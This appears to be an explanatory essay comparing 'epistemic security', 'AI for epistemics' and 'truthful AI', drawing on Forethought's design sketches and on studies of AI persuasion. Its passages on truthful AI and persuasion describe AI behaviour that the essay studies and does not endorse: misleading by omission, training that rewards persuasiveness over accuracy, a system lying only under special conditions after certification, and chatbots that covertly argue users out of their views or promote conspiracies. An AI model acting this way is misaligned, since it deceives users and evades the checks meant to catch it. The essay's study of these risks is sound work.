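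One winning program searched published papers for errors serious enough to justify retraction. Another marked the passages of a LessWrong post that its commenters disputed, and the third helped users weigh options in a table. Manifund acknowledged that two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, the co-host, and that the projects had no clear route to wider use. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit asked at the start how anyone could tell that a tool improves people's thinking and is not just "a fun UI with knobs to play with". A one-day event could not settle that question. Afterwards, some judges and participants wondered whether "AI for Epistemics" was a good name.

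Some programs offered larger sums for similar work under other names. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran from July to October 2025, offered $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks' work on tools for "coordination and epistemics". According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support.

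In June 2026 the foundation, known as FLF, set aside about $200,000 for a competition, which Sourbut and Jacobson announced in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*. Entrants had to use AI to build reliable, reusable bodies of evidence, and FLF offered three test cases: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, and whether eggs are good for you. The COVID-19 case shows how hard this can be, since six analysts had applied the same branch of statistics to the same evidence and reached results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

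### Five designs for a more honest internet

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published that December, describes five tools that AI could make possible:

- *Community notes for everything* would extend a feature of the social network X, where readers add context to misleading posts and a note appears if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI would write notes for the whole web and predict which ones readers would approve.
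- *Rhetoric highlighting* would underline loaded language, unsupported claims and citations that misrepresent their source.
- *Reliability tracking* would score public figures on whether their factual claims, predictions and promises held up.
- *Epistemic virtue evals* would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation, for example by swapping the company named in a question to see whether a model favours its own maker.
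- *Provenance tracing* would let a reader follow any claim back through its citations to the original data.

In the flood town, the woman on the lowest street might have learned from a community note that the clip of the mayor was fake, and she could have used provenance tracing to follow the warning back to the gauges.

Forethought's rough cost estimates suggest that money is not the main obstacle. They put a note on a short post at one to ten cents, which is trivial if ten thousand people read the post. Rhetoric highlighting costs more. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. If the software queries a model five times per sentence and each query uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour's reading takes three million tokens. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Few people would pay that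 for everything they read, but a newspaper could pay once and show the result to every reader.

Getting people to use the tools is the harder problem, because the tools do the most good when many people have them, and most people will not seek them out. Forethought suggests building them into browsers and social networks, or giving them to experts whom others rely on, much as weather satellites help people who never look at satellite data. Reliability tracking could also meet resistance, since unreliable public figures would have strong reason to attack their scores, set up rival trackers or sue.

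Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a change in how speakers behave. In what it calls a "high-honesty equilibrium", people expect honesty and look into suspicious claims, so lying rarely benefits the liar. In a "low-honesty equilibrium", everyone expects lies, so another lie does the liar little harm. Making claims easy to check could push a society from the low state towards the high one. This is plausible for a company whose customers care about its record, but much less certain for a politician whose supporters already distrust the people doing the checking.

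A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter also points out that convincing fakes may do less harm by fooling people than by making them realise, correctly, how hard fakes are to spot, so that they stop trying. Someone who has given up will not open a provenance tree, so notes that appear unprompted are more likely to reach that person than tools that rely on curiosity.

### When AI builds the tools

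*AI for AI for Epistemics* starts from the fact that AI is doing more and more of the work of research and software development. Forethought argues that weak models held epistemic tools back a couple of years earlier, but by 2026 many useful tools were possible and nobody had built them. If AI can build them, anyone with enough computing power will be able to produce strong tools quickly. The remaining difficulties will be getting people to trust the right tools and checking that the tools track the truth.

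In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) also expects philosophy research to become "capital-intensive", with AI systems driving a significant part of it. This is worrying in philosophy because money can multiply the output, but nobody has a reliable test of whether that output is right.

Forethought calls the resulting danger "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Suppose developers train an AI to clarify difficult concepts and reward it whenever users find an explanation helpful. People are bad at telling whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them, so the training may reward persuasiveness. Using a second AI to judge the explanations doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check that AI's judgments. Forethought suggests that, in the worst case, humanity could hand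 the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat digital minds that deserve moral concern.

The other main danger is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool can keep its position without deserving it. For example, a fact-checker that is right 80 per cent of the time might come installed on most phones, and a year later a rival might be right 95 per cent of the time. Many people would ask the checker they already have which is better, and its maker would have a commercial reason to make it recommend itself. A propagandist could also exploit this head start deliberately.

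In January 2024, Finnveden gave the chance to build a reputation early as a reason to get started, since a trustworthy organisation might gain a "semi-permanent advantage". Trust lock-in is the same effect when a worse organisation gains that advantage. Forethought still favours early adoption where the main obstacle is that nobody uses the tools. It answers the objection that this risks lock-in by saying that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it might be bad if the people most worried about lock-in left the field to everyone else. This is a good reply if those people build better tools than their rivals, but good intentions do not ensure that, particularly where nobody can measure quality.

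The greater danger depends on the tool. Forethought worries less about forecasting tools because they can build a public track record. It worries most about lock-in with misinformation trackers, because a tool that millions of people trust to settle what is true has enormous influence. Building a good tracker now takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automation could increase the risk by replacing that judgement with computing power, which anyone with money can buy. For conceptual research tools, epistemic misalignment is the greater concern.

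Forethought's most practical proposal is to build open tools, so that outsiders can settle disputes about a tool's trustworthiness by inspecting how it works and how it has behaved. The organisations with enough money to build the best tools may not aim to serve the public, so Forethought suggests that smaller groups with better incentives publish evaluations of those tools, which is much cheaper than building competing ones. Inspection will get harder, though, as AI systems pass information to one another. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes "profound challenges" for trust, verification and attribution when a claim passes through several AI systems before reaching a person.

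### Will people still think for themselves?

Even an honest tool that people rightly trust could make them worse at reasoning. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which people have less incentive to reason through a task as models get better at it. On this account, letting a model do the reasoning saves each user time, but society loses some of its collective intelligence when most people do it.

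Forethought lists this "epistemic dependency" among its lesser worries. Stuhlmüller's remarks at the hackathon suggest the reply that people will use AI to make decisions regardless, and those who refuse will not be able to compete, so the tools might as well help users think. That is a good reason to improve the tools, but it does not show that users will remain able to judge for themselves.

Some developers try to protect human judgement by limiting what the AI does. Bruce Lewis won $5,000 in FLF's competition with an add-on for HowTruthful, his website for rating claims and the arguments for and against them. Lewis (2026) explains in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* that he had always rejected the idea of using AI because he wanted humans to make the final judgement. He then saw that it could do the tedious work of breaking essays and videos into separate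 claims and connecting them. People still rate each claim themselves, on a scale from one to five. The AI influences those ratings because it chooses which claims to extract and how to word them, but users can overrule it. To find out whether this preserves people's ability to reason in practice, someone would have to take the tool away after a few months and test how well they manage without it.

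## Truthful AI, and how the two terms meet and are confused

"Truthful AI" is a third term in this area, older than "AI for epistemics". In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to a stricter standard against falsehood than it applies to people. They worried that a single system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. It could even tell experts the truth and lie only to those who know least about a subject, so that nobody able to expose the lie would hear it.

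### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* calls an AI honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if what it states is true, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An AI that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only its beliefs and they are all true. An honest AI that has false beliefs can still be untruthful. For example, the flood town's AI is honest but not truthful if it says that the river will stay below the wall and believes this because a gauge is stuck.

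Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as the standard mainly because outsiders can check a statement against the world, while it is very hard to establish what an AI believes, or whether it has beliefs. They also saw a loophole in requiring only honesty, because an AI rewarded in training both for being honest and for saying something false may learn to believe the falsehood. For example, a property developer's AI sales assistant could come to believe that the low-lying streets never flood.

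No system can be right about everything, so *Truthful AI* proposed a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The flood town's AI was negligent if two other gauges showed the river rising, but wrong without being negligent if all the available evidence pointed to a safe river. Laws against lying often require proof that the speaker meant to deceive or that someone was harmed, but this standard requires neither. It would also become stricter as AI improved.

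Two kinds of institution could apply it. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Either could be a government body, an industry scheme or something decentralised like Wikipedia. Certifiers would have to make sure the company released the same system it had submitted, and that the system did not start lying under special conditions. Evans and colleagues compare this danger to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

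Adjudicators would be open to political capture, like anyone who rules on what is false. Evans and colleagues would limit the damage by letting an AI express almost any view as long as it also expressed enough doubt. It could say that the Earth seems flat to it, for example, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This protects unusual ideas quite well, but it is a weaker safeguard against a government that controls the adjudicator, although people would remain free to say what their AI systems could not.

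### Why true statements are not enough

Truthful AI would serve both other aims. People who can rely on what AI systems tell them are harder to deceive and can build on what those systems discover. But suppose the woman on the lowest street asks the property developer's assistant whether to leave. It replies that the river stayed within its banks after the last evacuation order, that the flood wall is in good repair, and that forecasters have been wrong before. All of this is true, but the assistant leaves out tonight's forecast, and so she stays home.

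Evans and colleagues say that a "broadly" truthful AI would not mislead people in this way, but they built their standard on the narrower sense of truthfulness because they thought the broad one too vague to enforce. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) likewise says that political chatbots' accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The remedy in *Truthful AI* is to ask follow-up questions, though this protects only people who think to ask them. The woman could ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" A truthful assistant would have to say yes, admit that it didn't know or refuse to answer, and a refusal should make her suspicious.

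A truthful system can also leave its users no better at reasoning. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who endorse a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it. If the claim is true, they have gained a true belief, which may be all they need during a flood, but they have not learned how to judge the next claim. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports some evidence of harm from a series of randomised trials, in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when working without it.

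### Did the two terms converge?

There is only weak evidence that epistemic security and AI for epistemics grew together between 2020 and 2025, as people who worried about AI began to look for ways it could help. Few documents appear to use both names. One of the closest examples is a wiki page, EA Crux Project's *Epistemics (Civ. Competence)*, which lists "Epistemic Tools" and "Epistemic Security" as separate responses to the same group of risks. Even if the page had combined them, a single wiki page would be weak evidence of a merger.

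The ideas, however, overlapped almost from the start. The 2020 report on epistemic security had already recommended that governments help people recognise trustworthy sources, which would improve people's judgement as well as protect it. A year later, Evans and colleagues cited that report in arguing that democracy works best when voters have true beliefs. They wanted to prevent mass deception and improve "public epistemics", and they expected one set of standards to do both. They had therefore proposed a programme combining the two aims about three years before the phrase "AI for epistemics" came into use.

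Many of the same people were also involved. Finnveden co-wrote *Truthful AI*, which thanks Shulman, Dafoe and Drexler in its acknowledgements. Dafoe and Drexler both knew of Avin's early work. By 2022 Seger was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe had led. In a network this small, people probably didn't use different terms because they were unaware of one another's work.

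Different audiences are a better explanation, since a civil servant and a programmer could work on the same problem for years without needing each other's term. Writers on epistemic security have mostly addressed governments, security professionals and, in the case of GFMD, supporters of independent media. Most of the money for AI for epistemics has come from foundations that pay people to build software. FLF's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* offered stipends to entrepreneurs and people early in their careers, with shared office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. Under another name, Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists similar projects, including an app that encourages people to question their own arguments.

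Some writers chose to focus on the risks. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) traced how existing AI could make catastrophes more likely by shifting power and weakening "information security". They accepted that AI could also help humanity respond to such dangers, but said they would discuss its benefits only minimally.

In 2026, work on defending collective reasoning and work on improving it came closer together, though under neither name. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) has Seger among its co-authors, along with Hackenburg, Costello and other researchers on persuasion. Its summary describes three ways AI could damage collective reasoning: manipulating people, doing their thinking for them, and creating feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. It also calls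 AI a possible "unprecedented lever for improving epistemics". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, likewise covers both the promise of personalised teaching and the risk that people lose skills. If the two fields merge, they may do so under a new label such as "epistemic risk".

### An end and a means

Epistemic security is a goal that AI may advance, undermine or have nothing to do with, while AI for epistemics is a means that may or may not protect anybody. Whether a project uses AI for epistemics and whether it improves epistemic security are therefore separate questions.

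| Project | Is it AI for epistemics? | Does it serve epistemic security? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for local news | No | Yes, if the papers stay independent |
| AI forecasting assistant | Yes | Depends on who uses it |
| AI-written context notes | Yes | Yes, if the notes are sound and nobody can rig the ratings |
| Chatbot that argues people out of false beliefs | Yes | Depends on who controls it |
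| Trusted AI fact-checker that is subtly wrong | In intention only | No, it is a threat |

Local news is the simplest case. A reporter who attends council meetings may discover, without using AI, that the council has cut the budget for maintaining the gauges. A forecasting assistant is harder to classify because its effect depends on how it is used. It strengthens the first of the four processes, producing information, if the council uses it to predict the river's level, but a hedge fund that uses it to trade shares improves its own beliefs without making the town safer.

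Context notes like those Forethought proposes would both help readers judge a post and weaken a disinformation campaign. But an attacker with enough fake accounts could imitate the cross-party approval that the notes rely on, and an AI that learns to predict approval might learn to write pleasing notes instead of accurate ones.

The faulty fact-checker shows why good intentions do not settle the second question. Evans and colleagues describe how hard such a fault could be to detect. Suppose a system gives each of ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, and nine are clearly true and one is clearly false. Its record looks perfect because nine out of ten is the rate it predicted, but whoever controls the system could have carefully chosen the false claim.

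The more people trust a checker, the more harm each remaining error can do. If a checker gets ten answers in 100 wrong and people act on one answer in ten, one mistake does harm on average. If a better checker gets only two wrong but people act on nine answers in ten, 1.8 mistakes do harm. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem with truthful AI, but reply that total harm may still fall and that people can take extra precautions when the stakes are high. That is reasonable advice for hospitals and governments, but people who trust a checker on their phone have little reason to double-check it, and trust lock-in could keep them using it for years.

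### Chatbots that change minds

The chatbot that argues people out of false beliefs is the most difficult of the five, because the same ability to persuade could also be used to mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 people, using chatbots that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The same models could raise or lower belief, and people were not inherently more resistant to an AI that misled them than to one that informed them.

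Some of the results did favour the truth. Arguing against the theories produced more large changes in belief than arguing for them, and a later correction could undo the damage from a misleading conversation. Debunking also had a large positive effect on participants' mock social media posts, while promoting a theory had little effect on them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at spreading conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards help when a responsible company runs the chatbot, but a propagandist with his own model can leave out the instruction. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the debunking method to theories that are still developing, which is when a town in Southport's position would need it.

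Political questions, by contrast, often have no agreed answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Ordinary recruits shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. In the two experiments that compared AI with recruits and debaters, AI shifted opinion by about 13.9 points. Debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies reached 9.7.

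The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt that the other side had lied to them (0.05, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that in earlier research, the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

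This makes it harder to separate good persuasion from bad. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but few people can inspect 37 claims in 15 minutes. Requiring an AI to state only truths would also help less here than it did with conspiracy theories, because somebody arguing for a false theory soon runs out of true things to say, whereas both sides of a dispute about taxes have plenty of facts to select from.

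In a fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence, so the effect extended beyond survey answers, at least for small sums. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

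An experiment closer to daily life gave much less cause for concern. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

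Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. Velez and colleagues' argument is convincing for assistants that people choose to use, but weaker for a campaign or a scammer whose AI sends the first message.

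The same limit applies to the helpful chatbot. Someone who is sure that the council invented the flood warning will seldom ask an AI to talk him out of it, and a few gentle corrections when the subject comes up may have as little effect as covert propaganda. Whether AI persuasion protects a society therefore depends on who can start the conversation and what rules the AI follows, as well as how persuasive it is.

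### Recurring confusions

The word "security" in "epistemic security" leads some people to think of cybersecurity. The two overlap when an intruder alters the readings from a river gauge. But stealing the council's payroll records breaches its cybersecurity without affecting what anyone knows about the river. And a forecasting model with no record of such heavy rain is an epistemic weakness that better cybersecurity would not fix.

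Content moderation, in which platforms remove or demote posts, is at most one tool of epistemic security. It acts only on what people have already posted, and it can do damage. For instance, if no official source has confirmed that water is coming over the wall, a platform might delete a resident's accurate report of it.

"AI for epistemics" sounds like the epistemology of AI, a branch of philosophy. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the study of how much AI can contribute to knowledge and understanding. One of his examples is AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. A philosopher asks whether its record justifies believing its next prediction when nobody fully understands how it works. Someone working on AI for epistemics would be more likely to build a tool that shows biologists which predictions to doubt, and the philosopher's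 answer should affect the tool's design.

People also confuse the accuracy of an AI with the accuracy of the society that uses it. Suppose the flood town has five independent sources, each right 85 per cent of the time, and believes whatever most of them say. The majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If everyone then switches to a single AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the town becomes less accurate, even though the AI is more accurate than any of the sources it replaced. Real sources are rarely independent, so the benefit of having five is usually smaller than this, but the AI's accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the town has gained or lost.

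Finally, the same measure can often serve both defence and improvement, even though the two can seem to compete, especially under a fixed budget. A second river gauge gives better forecasts in ordinary weather and exposes tampering with the first. Similarly, in Seger's argument from a rising threshold, raising a society's actual level of epistemic security closes the gap just as well as preventing a fall. But the two aims sometimes conflict. If the town's phones blocked every message without an official signature, they would stop the fake clip of the mayor but also a neighbour's photograph of the rising water.
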